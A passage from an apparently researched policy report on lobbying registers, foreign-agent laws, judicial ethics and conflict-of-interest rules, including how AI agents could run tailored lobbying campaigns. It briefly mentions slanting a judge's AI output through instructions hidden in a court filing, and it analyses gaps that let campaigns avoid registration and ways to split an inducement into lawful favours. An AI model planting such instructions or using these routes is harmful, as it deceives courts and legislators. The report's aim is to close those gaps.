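The ranges are wide. For the result on regulators, the votes of judges who attended also showed a trend in the three years before the course, so some may have enrolled because their views were already shifting. The trend disappeared in several alternative analyses, but Ash and colleagues could not rule this explanation out. They also calculated that the courses could account for a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism since the mid-1970s. That calculation is much weaker because it relies on an estimated effect of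 5 percentage points with a standard error of 7.

Even so, the study is better evidence about influence on real judicial decisions than experiments on the general public. The conduct it describes broke no rule on private contact, because the lectures concerned no pending case and Rule 2.9 did not apply. Attending one would not normally be grounds for recusal either. Under the Supreme Court's 2023 code, Justices should avoid meetings organised by a group that they know has a substantial financial interest in a current or imminent case. But a university centre with no such interest could still host judges using money from companies that have one.

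Manne admitted judges in order of application, partly to avoid accusations that he was recruiting those whom particular donors wanted to reach. That safeguard would not restrain a sponsor who used AI to write a research newsletter for one judge. Such a newsletter might have much less effect than two weeks of classes with eminent economists, and Ash and colleagues suggested that judges would have seen through obviously biased teaching. Banning outside courses would also deprive judges of useful knowledge. A milder remedy is to require organisers to disclose who pays for the courses.

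### Whether AI output counts as an outside communication

A judge who asks an AI system about a case gets an answer that the parties do not see. The National Center for State Courts' interim guidance, *AI & the courts*, suggests that this could breach the Model Code in three ways. AI output could "arguably" be one of the "other communications" that Rule 2.9 forbids judges to consider, because it brings outside information into the decision. Relying on it could also amount to independent investigation. And a system that offers an opinion on legal policy could be an improper external influence under Rule 2.4.

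An interim policy from Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has allowed judges and court staff to use generative AI, within limits, since 8 December 2025. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued two days later by the Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board, does not mention Rule 2.9 or ex parte contact. It relies instead on judges' duties to be competent, supervise staff and maintain public confidence. Judges must understand the tools, check the output as they would check a law clerk's work, and make the decision themselves. These requirements fit the view that an AI system is like a clerk, but the board did not rule on whether AI output is an outside communication.

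Supporters of that view can point to the exception for consulting court staff. Others compare AI systems to legal databases, which judges search without telling anyone. Maryland's version of the ban, *Rule 18-102.9*, gives the database comparison some support. It limits the ban on investigation to "adjudicative facts" (the facts of the particular dispute). According to a committee note, the rule does not regulate judicial notice of law.

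An AI system is only partly like a database or a clerk. A database returns published texts that both sides can read, whereas an AI system composes an answer that nobody else has seen. A clerk works for the judge, but a private provider usually controls the AI system. The exception also covers only court staff, court officials and other judges.

How a judge's use of an AI system should be treated probably depends largely on the question. A judge who asks for cases on a point of law and then reads them is doing research, while one who asks what a defendant did is investigating the facts, whether a person or an AI system answers. Asking which side has the better legal argument is most like seeking advice from an outside expert, which Rule 2.9 permits if the judge gives the parties notice and lets them respond. For an AI system, that would mean showing them the question and the answer.

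Judges may resist such a requirement, because they keep their conversations with clerks private and a list of their questions to an AI could reveal their thinking. Pennsylvania does not require disclosure, though the board recommends that judges and their staff keep track of their AI use. Those records would matter most if someone had slanted the output by altering the system or hiding instructions to it in a court filing. The judge would then unknowingly receive one side's argument, and the other side could not answer it without seeing the output.

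## Registers of lobbying and foreign influence

Unlike judges, who must refuse private conversations about a pending case, legislators may discuss a bill with almost anyone, so most rules on approaches to them require disclosure instead of forbidding contact. A *lobbying register* is a public record of paid lobbyists and their clients. A *foreign influence register* covers people who act for foreign governments or other foreign clients. Both can help legislators, reporters and rival groups find out who is behind an argument, though neither keeps the argument from reaching a legislator.

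### How lobbying registers work

The main US federal lobbying law is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one contact with a covered official, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff, the president, and generals and admirals, but not judges.

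The lobbyist's firm or employer must register within 45 days. A lobbying firm is exempt for any client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists is exempt if it spends $16,000 or less. Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025) describes these sums as low and the threshold for being a lobbyist as relatively high.

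Registered firms file quarterly reports on their clients, lobbyists, issues and income. The reports list the chambers of Congress that a firm lobbied, but not the individual legislators. A firm that pressed one wavering senator fifty times and a firm that wrote once to every senator would both report only that they had lobbied the Senate.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checks a sample of lobbyists' disclosure reports each year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), it examined 101 of 71,497 quarterly reports. It estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports, but that about 22 percent of reports may have omitted a lobbyist's previous government job.

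Enforcement is weaker. Congressional officials referred 12,391 cases of missing reports for 2016 to 2025 to the US Attorney's Office in Washington. By December 2025, lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46 percent of those cases, and the office reported no civil or criminal action in 2025. The law does not require GAO to look for lobbyists who never registered, so its figures provide little information about hidden lobbying.

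Other systems differ in whom they cover and how much they publish:

| System | Who must report | Contacts covered | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1995 Act | Firms and organisations with a qualifying lobbyist | Spoken, written or electronic contact with Congress and senior executive officials | Issues, money and chambers lobbied, 20 days after each quarter |
| Canada, monthly communication reports | Paid consultants, and organisations whose staff do a significant amount of lobbying | Spoken contact arranged in advance with legislators, ministers and senior officials | The official's name, the date and the subject, by the 15th of the next month |
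| Ireland, 2015 Act | Employers with more than ten staff, advocacy bodies with at least one, and paid third parties | Spoken or written contact with ministers, legislators, councillors and senior officials | Officials' names, the subject and the result sought, three times a year |
| UK, 2014 Act | Consultants who lobby for paying clients | Contact with ministers and the most senior civil servants | Clients' names, each quarter |
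| European Parliament, since November 2023 | The members themselves | Scheduled meetings with lobbyists and foreign officials | Each meeting, on the Parliament's website |

Canada's monthly reports show most clearly who is putting pressure on a particular legislator, because they name the official and appear within weeks. However, lobbyists don't have to file a monthly report for emails. Ireland's law covers emails and letters, applies regardless of the hours spent lobbying, and generally makes the organisation responsible for reporting. Each country has an independent regulator that enforces its rules, the Commissioner of Lobbying in Canada and the Standards in Public Office Commission in Ireland.

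The UK Act also has its own registrar, but it gives legislators almost no protection. A consultant could lobby every backbench MP without registering, and a company's own employees never have to register.

Fast disclosure matters most when a vote is near. If a group lobbies the US Senate on 1 July, its quarterly report is due on 20 October, 111 days later. A Canadian report on a meeting that day would be due on 15 August. Both deadlines would be too late to help legislators voting on emergency powers that same week.

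### Legislative footprints and the Qatar scandal

A *legislative footprint* is a public record of who contacted lawmakers about a bill and what they supplied. Unlike a lobbying register, which is organised by lobbyist, a footprint lists everyone who tried to shape a particular bill. In the European Parliament, the member who leads work on a bill must attach a list of the people and organisations that supplied input.

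The European Parliament tightened its rules after a bribery scandal. In December 2022 Belgian police arrested several people, including Eva Kaili, one of the Parliament's vice-presidents, and seized about €1.5 million in cash. Investigators suspected that Qatar and Morocco had paid to influence the Parliament's decisions. Both countries and Kaili denied wrongdoing. Fight Impunity, a campaign group run by a former MEP at the centre of the case, had not joined the EU's lobbying register.

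Before the scandal, only members with leading roles on legislation had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Since November 2023, every member has had to publish these meetings, as well as meetings with diplomats and other representatives of non-EU governments. The rule also covers meetings that an assistant attends in the member's place.

A member who takes cash from a foreign government is unlikely to publish the meeting, so the new rule would probably not have prevented the alleged bribery. It could still help investigators, because if colleagues list their meetings with the same visitor, a gap in one member's list becomes suspicious. An unreported meeting is also easier to prove than a bribe, because investigators don't have to show what the money bought. Rules on gifts and payments deal with the bribe itself.

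Requiring officials to report contacts has another advantage where AI is involved, because the duty applies even if the sender does not count as a lobbyist. But the European Parliament's rule covers meetings and not messages, and legislators cannot disclose a sponsor that the sender has hidden from them.

### Foreign influence registers

Foreign influence registers ask whom a person is acting for, and most have no minimum number of hours or contacts.

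| Scheme | Who must register | Deadline | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), 1938 | People doing political or publicity work at the request of a foreign government, party, company or individual | 10 days, then reports every six months | In force, with narrower criminal enforcement |
| Australia, 2018 | People seeking political influence for a foreign government, a body or person tied to one, or a foreign political organisation | 14 days | In force |
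| UK, July 2025 | People whom a foreign power directs to carry out or arrange political influence; for listed states, almost any activity | 28 days, or 10 for listed states | 11 public entries in March |
| Canada, 2024 Act | People who have an arrangement with a foreign state or its proxy to influence politics or government | 14 days | No working register by June |

FARA filings contain much more detail than reports under the domestic lobbying law. The Washington Examiner's *Registrants Political Activities as of 10/21/2025* (2025) compiles contacts from the filings. One entry records that a lobbyist for Bahrain's embassy phoned Representative Rich McCormick's chief of staff on 27 August 2025 about the annual defence bill. If domestic reports were this specific, anyone could see which offices a campaign had singled out.

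Some foreign clients can avoid that level of detail. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2026) lists eight exemptions, including one for lobbyists who register under the 1995 Act instead. A foreign company's lobbyist can often use that exemption, but a lobbyist cannot use it when a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary. According to FARA.us' *Origins and Purpose*, FARA registrations fell sharply after Congress created the exemption and recovered after 2016, when reports of foreign interference in the US election drew attention to the law.

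Australia's scheme has been less successful. A parliamentary committee reviewed it in 2024, found significant flaws and called for substantial reform. One of the scheme's more useful powers lets the government publicly declare that an organisation has ties to a foreign state, so people who work for the organisation cannot plausibly say they did not know about those ties. According to the Attorney-General's Department, it made such a declaration in May 2026 about Pravfond, a Russian foundation that says it protects the rights of compatriots abroad.

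The UK scheme has two tiers. One covers political influence on behalf of any foreign power, while an *enhanced tier* covers a much wider range of activity on behalf of states that the government lists. Russia and Iran were on that list when the scheme began, but China was not. Eight months later, on 5 March 2026, the public register had 11 entries, according to a parliamentary answer by the minister Dan Jarvis reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026).

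That number is hard to interpret. The government withholds some entries for safety or commercial reasons, and most enhanced-tier entries stay private. Foreign powers may also have few such arrangements, or the people involved may not have registered. According to Parallel Parliament, Jarvis declined in April to give figures on prosecutions, leaving them for an annual report due after 30 June.

Nebraska's register raises the same doubt. Since October 2025 the US state has required agents of "adversary nations" and foreign terrorist organisations to register. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office (2026) reported that nobody had registered in the first six months.

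Canada passed its law in June 2024, after concern about foreign interference in its elections. Foster Moore's *Registry News* (2026) noted in June 2026 that the country still had no working register, six months after the government published draft rules.

### US enforcement since 2025

FARA has rarely led to criminal charges in peacetime. According to FARA.us, prosecutors brought 19 criminal cases during the Second World War era, two between 1967 and 1987, and ten between 1988 and 2018. Cases became more common after a critical audit in 2016.

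On 5 February 2025 Attorney General Pamela Bondi limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) to "conduct similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She also disbanded the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Influence Task Force. The law firm Saul Ewing's annual review, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), found that the government brought no significant new FARA prosecutions in 2025, although registrations rose slightly. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) found that most public enforcement that year continued cases from the previous administration.

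The change affected the case against Representative Henry Cuellar, whom prosecutors charged in 2024 under a companion law that bars public officials from acting as foreign agents. They alleged that he took bribes from Azerbaijan's government and a Mexican bank. The Justice Department cited Bondi's memo when it asked a judge to dismiss the foreign-agent charges, and the judge agreed in August 2025. President Trump pardoned Cuellar in December, which ended the remaining bribery and conspiracy case. The year before the dismissal, prosecutors had won their first conviction under the same law, against Senator Robert Menendez, who had acted for Egypt.

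Some criminal enforcement continued. FARA.us reports that in May 2026 a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman, of failing to register. Rivera's consulting firm had signed a $50 million contract with a subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company, and prosecutors said he agreed to lobby Congress and the White House. In September the Justice Department reminded foreign agents of the penalties for not registering. The law firm Wiley wrote in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) that this might signal more enforcement after a relatively quiet year.

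The Justice Department planned to make registration less common. In an August notice, it promised a final rule expanding the exemptions that corporations and law firms use most, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). By November the department had also deferred its prosecution of Sue Mi Terry, a foreign policy analyst whom it had accused of working for South Korea, according to a headline on FARA.us.

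A president can weaken a register without repealing it by telling prosecutors which cases to bring, and could use the same power against critics. In September 2025 Trump directed counterterrorism investigators to look for violations of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) by non-governmental organisations that support domestic terrorism. In a May 2026 review, the law firm Saul Ewing found no resulting prosecutions. But a government that wanted to abuse its power would have reason to investigate campaign groups that oppose it and leave its own foreign backers alone.

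### Warnings from security services

Security services sometimes warn legislators about a particular person or method. These warnings do not depend on the suspected agent registering, and can reach legislators long before any prosecution.

On 13 January 2022 the Speaker of the House of Commons circulated an alert from MI5, the UK's domestic security service, about Christine Lee, a London solicitor. MI5 said that Lee had engaged in political interference on behalf of the Chinese Communist Party. She had donated several hundred thousand pounds to fund the office of Barry Gardiner, a Labour MP. Her son, who worked for Gardiner, resigned the same day.

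The alert therefore had an immediate effect in one office, but no public evidence shows whether it changed how other MPs behaved. Prosecutors did not charge Lee, who denied the allegation. She took MI5 to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, and lost in December 2024.

A second alert, on 18 November 2025, concerned LinkedIn profiles in the names of two recruiters. MI5 believed that Chinese intelligence was using them to contact people in and around Parliament, collect information and build long-term relationships. China's embassy rejected the accusation. The number of people who stopped replying to the recruiters is not public. The South China Morning Post's *US and ‘Five Eyes’ allies warn of LinkedIn China spying threat* (2026) reports that the FBI, MI5 and other agencies issued a joint warning about recruitment through such sites seven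 months after the alert, so the method was evidently still in use. MI5 has since issued alerts outside Parliament too, and *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) describes one to academics who contributed to a Chinese research institute.

AI makes warnings about named profiles go out of date sooner, because an operator can quickly create another recruiter with a convincing photograph and career history. A description of the method should stay useful for longer, because an MP who knows that recruiters often start with flattering offers of consultancy work can be suspicious of the next one too.

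Warnings also give a security service power over legislators' contacts. Lee could challenge the warning about her before a tribunal, but only after it had damaged her reputation. A government that controlled its security service could issue a false warning about an opposition donor just before an important vote, leaving legislators little time to check it.

### An AI agent that writes to every legislator

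Suppose a trade association opposes a bill, and an employee tells an AI agent to write to all 535 members of the US Congress. The agent studies each member's votes and speeches, then sends each a different email in the association's name.

Each email is a lobbying contact under the 1995 Act. Compliance slides by Gross (2025) list emails, texts and direct messages as direct lobbying. But there may be no lobbyist, because the Act defines a lobbyist as an individual, which appears to exclude the AI agent. That leaves the employee who set it up as the obvious candidate.

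That employee makes far more than one contact but probably doesn't reach the time threshold. A full-time employee works about 520 hours in a quarter, so the 20 percent threshold is 104 hours. Writing the emails by hand at half an hour each would take about 268 hours, or 51 percent of the quarter. Setting up and supervising the agent might take ten hours, or 2 percent. The legislators receive the same number of tailored messages either way, but the association has to register only if someone writes them by hand.

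The result may differ for an outside consultant, because the Act compares lobbying time with the time spent on that client. A consultant whose only work for the association is this campaign spends all of the association's time on lobbying. But the consultant's firm can stay off the register by charging $3,500 or less a quarter, which is easier when software writes the emails. In principle, a company whose AI agents did all the work would not be a lobbying firm, because the guidance defines a lobbying firm as one with at least one individual who is a lobbyist.

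If the association is already on the register, it should include the campaign's cost in its quarterly report. But the report would show only that the association lobbied the House and Senate, not that it sent 535 different arguments.

Ireland's law covers this case better. An association with at least one employee would normally have to report such emails to Irish legislators, however little time they took. But an ordinary company with ten or fewer staff is exempt when it lobbies for itself on most subjects, and AI lets a small company run a campaign that once required a large company. Canada could require registration if the employee's lobbying were significant enough, but the emails would not appear in monthly reports. The UK Act would not cover the messages to backbenchers, and the European Parliament's meeting rule would not apply to emails.

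FARA fits an AI campaign better in one respect, because a person in the United States who runs one for a foreign client may have to register even if the work takes ten minutes. That person would also have to label the messages as coming from a foreign agent. But FARA covers agents who act within the United States. A foreign government that once needed a Washington consultant could have its own staff run the campaign from abroad, and there might then be nobody in the country to register.

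Registration is also harder to enforce against short campaigns. Saul Ewing describes a 2024 ruling, *Attorney General v. Wynn*, in which a federal appeals court held that the duty to register ends when the agent stops working for the foreign client, so the government could not use a civil lawsuit to force a former agent to register. An AI campaign could be over before officials noticed it. Prosecutors could still bring criminal charges for up to five years, but only if the violation was wilful.

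A better trigger for registration would be the number of officials an organisation contacts, regardless of who or what writes the messages. For example, a law could require an organisation to report within a week if it sends individually tailored messages to more than fifty legislators. It would need an exemption for small voluntary groups, or a tenants' association using AI to write to its state legislature would face the same paperwork as an oil company. A covert sponsor could try to avoid registration by working through an exempt group, so the law would also need to require disclosure of who paid.

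### Campaigns through constituents

An organisation can also ask constituents to write to their own legislators, a practice known as *grassroots lobbying*. The US Act generally does not count efforts to mobilise the public as lobbying. According to Gross, one permitted method of calculating spending excludes grassroots work, while another, based on tax rules, includes it. Canada requires registered lobbyists to disclose appeals to the public, and Ireland treats organising a grassroots campaign as lobbying.

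The distinction was clearer when campaigners supplied form letters, which legislative staff could easily recognise. *AI-Powered Government Relations Intelligence*, an advertisement for Legisletter, a commercial service, offers files on the votes, committee work and districts of all 535 members of Congress, and contact details for more than 12,500 congressional staff. The service's AI writes a different letter for each supporter so that congressional offices will not count the letters as a batch.

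In one scenario in the advertisement, a technology company discovers a hostile amendment 72 hours before a committee vote. It checks the committee's membership, uses electoral margins to identify swing votes, and sends its employees a link. Within 48 hours, committee members receive 1,200 unique letters. The campaign page can carry the client's branding, so the people writing never see Legisletter's name.

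Legisletter's marketing shows that a company already sells profiling and tailored messages as a single service, though it does not show that such letters change votes. The profiles draw on political and demographic information rather than private weaknesses, and the company says it verifies that every sender has a real address in the district, which should exclude invented constituents. In a campaign aimed at a Southern California air board, by contrast, some residents denied sending comments submitted in their names.

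It is harder to say who is speaking when a real constituent approves a letter that a company planned and software wrote. The constituent may sincerely agree with every word, but a legislator who receives 1,200 of these letters may read them as evidence of independent local concern, without knowing that one company organised them. A short notice naming the organiser and its client would correct that impression without stopping the letters. The notice would need to be on the letter itself, because a quarterly report would arrive months after the vote.

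### Who benefits from open records

Registers let outsiders detect patterns that no single legislator can see. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) calculated that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *The Leniency Lobby* (2026) compiled 3,002 FARA filings to study what high-risk clients wanted from US lobbyists. Disclosure also helps opponents answer a lobbyist's argument, much as the rules on private contact with judges help the other side in court.

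Those records are open to lobbyists too. In *AI and Political Lobbying*, an early 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders warned that AI could find the legislators with the most leverage over an issue and tailor messages to them. They pointed out that democracies publish much of the data this would require. By then, a research group had already used language models to decide whether a bill affected a company and to draft a letter to the bill's sponsor. Legisletter now includes data on which organisations are lobbying on a bill and how much they spend, so the disclosure system supplies some of the targeting information.

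James D'Angelo and Brent Ranalli objected more broadly in *The Dark Side of Sunlight* (2019) that opening up Congress in the 1970s helped lobbyists more than the public, because lobbyists have the time and money to watch what each lawmaker does. Someone who buys or threatens a legislator needs to know whether the legislator complied, and a public vote shows this.

That objection is stronger against public votes and open committee meetings than against lobbying registers. A register entry shows that a lobbyist met a legislator, but not whether the legislator gave in. Abolishing registers would also hide the people doing the profiling, while leaving votes, speeches and election results available for them to use. Making votes secret would do serious harm, because voters need to see them to hold legislators to account.

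The objection does count against publishing unnecessary detail about staff. If a contact log names a junior aide, a foreign intelligence service can use it to learn whom to approach about a defence bill. Publishing only the legislator's name, the subject, the client and the date would preserve most of the public benefit, and investigators could keep the aide's name in a private file.

AI may reduce the advantage that well-funded groups have in reading these records, since a local newspaper can now search 71,497 quarterly reports at little cost. But searching the reports cannot reveal a campaign that nobody had to report, so closing the gaps in who must register would probably help the public more than restricting access to them.

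## Conflicts of interest, gifts and financial disclosure

A *conflict of interest* is a private interest that could distort an official's judgment, whether or not it does. Conflict-of-interest rules are the main defence against inducement because they deal with what an official stands to gain, which registers of who approached the official don't show.

Suppose a colonel's wife owns shares in a drone maker. The colonel has an *actual* conflict when choosing between that company and a rival. The conflict is only *potential* while the colonel serves in an unrelated post, because the shares would become relevant only after a transfer to the procurement office. If the wife sold the shares last year but an old public report still lists them, the conflict is *apparent*, because outsiders could reasonably suspect a conflict that no longer exists.

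A bribe is different because someone offers a benefit to influence an official act, and prosecutors have to prove that corrupt purpose. A conflict can exist without a second party or any wrongdoing, since the colonel's wife may have inherited the shares. Conflict rules can therefore apply before anything has gone wrong, and without proof of anyone's motives.

### Four remedies

If a colonel's family owns shares in a company bidding for a drone contract, the weakest remedy is *disclosure*. The colonel reports the shares and keeps working on the contract, so disclosure works only if someone reads the report and acts on it. Under *recusal*, another officer takes over the contract. Under *divestment*, the family must sell the shares or move them into a *blind trust*, whose manager trades without telling the owners. The family still knows what it put in, so a blind trust removes the conflict only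 as the manager replaces the original holdings. *Prohibition* rules out the interest from the start, for example by barring procurement officers and their spouses from owning defence shares.

A stronger remedy for a conflict of interest is not always better. Recusal suits officers and most judges because someone else can make the decision. A legislator has no substitute, so recusal leaves constituents without a vote on the matter. Prohibiting conflicting interests may discourage people with businesses from seeking office.

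### The main US rules

US federal law treats the three kinds of gatekeeper differently:

| Rule | Members of Congress | Federal judges | Military officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery law | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Stepping aside over a financial interest | Each member decides | Required by Section 455 | Required by Section 208 |
| Annual public financial report (Ethics in Government Act, 1978) | Yes | Yes | Generals and admirals |
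| Prompt reports of share trades over $1,000 | Yes, under the STOCK Act of 2012 | Yes, since the 2022 Act | Generals and admirals, under the STOCK Act |
| Gifts | Under $50 each and under $100 a year from one source; generally none from lobbyists or their clients | Generally none from people with business before the court | Generally up to $20 each and $50 a year from one source with business before the department |

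Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or a prospective employer count as the official's own, but those of adult children, parents and siblings do not. The person responsible for the official's appointment can waive the ban in advance after finding the interest too small to affect the official's work. The public can request a copy of the waiver, but a president who wanted to win over officers would still have authority over the people who grant these waivers.

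Prosecutions under Section 208 are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page of federal prosecution statistics, lists two for fiscal year 2026. The low number could reflect good compliance, a preference for internal discipline or weak enforcement.

Congress passed the Ethics in Government Act after Watergate. The Act requires annual reports of assets, outside income, gifts, and debts over $10,000, with most values given in broad ranges. The STOCK Act confirmed that insider trading law applies to members of Congress and made them report trades sooner, but the usual fine for a late report is only $200.

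Canada relies less on disclosure than the United States does. Its members of parliament may not debate or vote on a question in which they have a private interest, although this does not include laws that affect the general public. Ministers have 120 days after their appointment to sell publicly traded shares or put them in a blind trust. An independent commissioner advises both groups and investigates breaches, whereas the ethics committee in each chamber of Congress is made up of that chamber's own members.

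### How the Supreme Court narrowed corruption law

Two Supreme Court rulings made it harder to prosecute officials who accept benefits. *McDonnell v. United States* (2016) concerned a businessman who gave Governor Bob McDonnell of Virginia and his wife about $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits. The businessman wanted state universities to study his company's dietary supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings, hosted an event and spoke to other officials.

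The Court unanimously overturned McDonnell's conviction. It held that an "official act" must be a decision or action on a specific matter that involves a formal exercise of government power, such as a vote or a contract award. Arranging a meeting does not qualify by itself, but pressing another official to make such a decision can. The justices worried that a broader reading would make criminals of officials who help constituents after accepting a campaign contribution or a lunch.

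In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the federal law used to convict James Snyder covers bribes but not *gratuities*, which are rewards for a past act without a prior agreement. Snyder was mayor of Portage, Indiana, when the city bought about $1.1 million worth of rubbish trucks from a local dealer. The dealer later paid him $13,000, which Snyder said was for consulting. A separate federal ban on gratuities still applies to federal officials, but gratuities to state legislators, state judges and city officials are now mostly a matter for state and local law.

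After these rulings, a patient sponsor has two safer approaches. It can pay for access without making the formal decision part of the bargain, or it can build a reputation for rewarding helpful state officials afterwards, so that nobody needs to make a promise.

### The proposed ban on share trading in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress could still buy and sell individual shares, according to ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026). They had to disclose a trade within 30 days of receiving notice of it, and no more than 45 days after it took place.

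The bill that got furthest was the Stop Insider Trading Act, which the House passed by 232 votes to 198 on 22 July (Roll Call, *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House*, 2026). Republicans had added an unrelated requirement for voters to show photo identification. Senate Democrats blocked the bill on 30 September, when a procedural motion received 53 of the 60 votes it needed (Roll Call, *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate*, 2026).

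The bill would stop members, their spouses and dependent children from buying shares, but let them keep shares they already own. They could sell after giving seven to 14 days' public notice. The penalty for a violation would be $2,000 or 10 percent of the transaction's value, whichever is greater, plus any gain.

Representative Bryan Steil then reintroduced the measure. Griffiths (2026) explained in *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back* that critics in both parties objected because it did not require members to sell their existing shares. The rival Restore Trust in Congress Act would require that, but it had not received a committee hearing since it was introduced in September 2025. A stricter Senate bill, which would also ban ownership by the president and vice president, had cleared a committee but not reached the floor.

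After the narrow bill stalled, House Republicans released a version on 4 December that also covers the president, vice president and Supreme Court, and a vote was expected the following week. The new version still restricts purchases rather than ownership. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, whose party was about to take control of the House, promised to pass a comprehensive ban in January.

A ban on buying shares would stop an outsider from rewarding a member with a share tip, a favour that leaves no payment to trace. But a member who already has most of their savings in one company would remain exposed to anyone able to affect its price unless they divested.

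### Evidence on public disclosure

The broadest evidence on disclosure is *Disclosure by Politicians* (2010), in which Djankov, La Porta and colleagues studied the rules for members of the lower house in 175 countries. They collected the laws and blank forms, then tried to obtain completed forms for the speaker and the first four members in alphabetical order. The law required disclosure in 109 countries, but they obtained completed forms in only 55, including four where disclosure was voluntary.

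They then compared disclosure with measures of government quality, adjusting for national income and democracy. On one measure, a corruption index where higher scores mean less corruption, countries where the public could see the forms scored 0.31 points higher, though this result was only marginally significant. Full public identification of assets, income sources and other interests was associated with a score 0.77 points higher than no public identification. Publishing the amounts had no such association with corruption.

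Simply requiring disclosure was associated with a score 0.47 points lower, and having a stronger body to check the forms with a score 0.86 points lower. Checking forms is unlikely to cause corruption, but countries with serious corruption may adopt more rules. The same reverse causation could affect the favourable results, and Djankov and colleagues stressed that their findings were correlations. The link between naming sources and corruption lost significance when they controlled for press freedom and fuel exports, although it held among the more democratic countries.

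### Evidence on donations and access

Campaign donations are the largest lawful benefit that most American legislators receive, and gift limits don't cover them. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether being a donor helps a person get a meeting. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet about a dozen of its members, all campaign donors, who wanted the representative to co-sponsor a bill banning a chemical. CREDO Action described the members as donors in its emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices and as constituents in its emails to the others.

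| Most senior person who met the group | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Representative or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The middle two differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, although the numbers are small. Eight "donor" groups met a representative or chief of staff, compared with three "constituent" groups. Being a donor mainly changed who attended the meeting rather than whether one took place. The emails did not say that anyone had given money to the representative being contacted, so a large donation to that representative might well have a bigger effect.

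The experiment provides almost no information about decisions. Equal shares of the two groups of offices co-sponsored the bill, but only nine representatives did in total, and Congress never voted on it. The Supreme Court held in *McDonnell* that the kind of favour Kalla and Broockman measured is not an official act by itself. That kind of favour also fits Thompson's account of institutional corruption.

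### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students estimated the value of coins in jars with help from advisers who could see the jars better. The experiment involved 146 students and six jars, according to Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate. Other advisers earned more when the estimates were high, and only some of the estimators they advised learned about this incentive.

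Advisers paid for accuracy valued the jars at about $16.50 each on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and about $24 when the estimator knew about it. Estimators who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggested that disclosure made advisers feel morally free to exaggerate, and gave them a reason to, because they expected estimators to discount their advice.

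Later experiments give conflicting evidence about how general the effect is. Cain and Banker (2020) argued in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure tends to look helpful in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy used coin jars in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* to study advisers with reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

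People can discount these advisers' estimates, but a conflicted judge's ruling or legislator's vote still has full effect. Voters can respond only at the next election, which is too late to affect a vote on emergency powers. Disclosure would be a poor substitute for recusal or divestment if it also makes some legislators feel entitled to vote in their own interest, as the coin-jar result hints.

### Financial reports as a guide to pressure points

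Public financial reports are among the data that AI can search for officials' weak points. A report may name the lender behind a large debt or show that most of a family's wealth depends on one company.

The Wall Street Journal's investigation of judges' shareholdings showed that searching financial disclosure reports can reveal conflicts, but it is only conjecture that the same methods could predict who would accept an inducement. Many people with large debts are honest, and an attacker who misjudges one of them risks being reported to the police.

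Djankov and colleagues' results suggest a way to limit the danger. If most of the benefit of disclosure comes from naming the sources of income and assets, legislatures could publish the sources and give the exact amounts only to an ethics office. Canada came close to this in 2008. On a scale from 0 to 1, Djankov and colleagues scored its public forms at 0.87 for identifying sources and 0.33 for amounts. Disclosing everything only to parliament would be a mistake, because private disclosure had no consistent relationship with better government.

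### Splitting an inducement into lawful favours

An outsider can also divide one large inducement into favours that look unrelated. Suppose someone wants a US senator's support and is willing to spend $200,000. Paying the senator would be a crime, but several other benefits face weaker rules:

| Benefit | Main rule | What may escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking fee | Sitting senators may not accept one | The same fee after leaving office |
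| Future job | The senator must report negotiations to the ethics committee within three business days | A hint that leads to no negotiation |
| Work for the senator's spouse | The annual report must name the source of earnings over $1,000 | The amount paid |
| Investment in an adult child's company | No general duty to report it | The whole investment |

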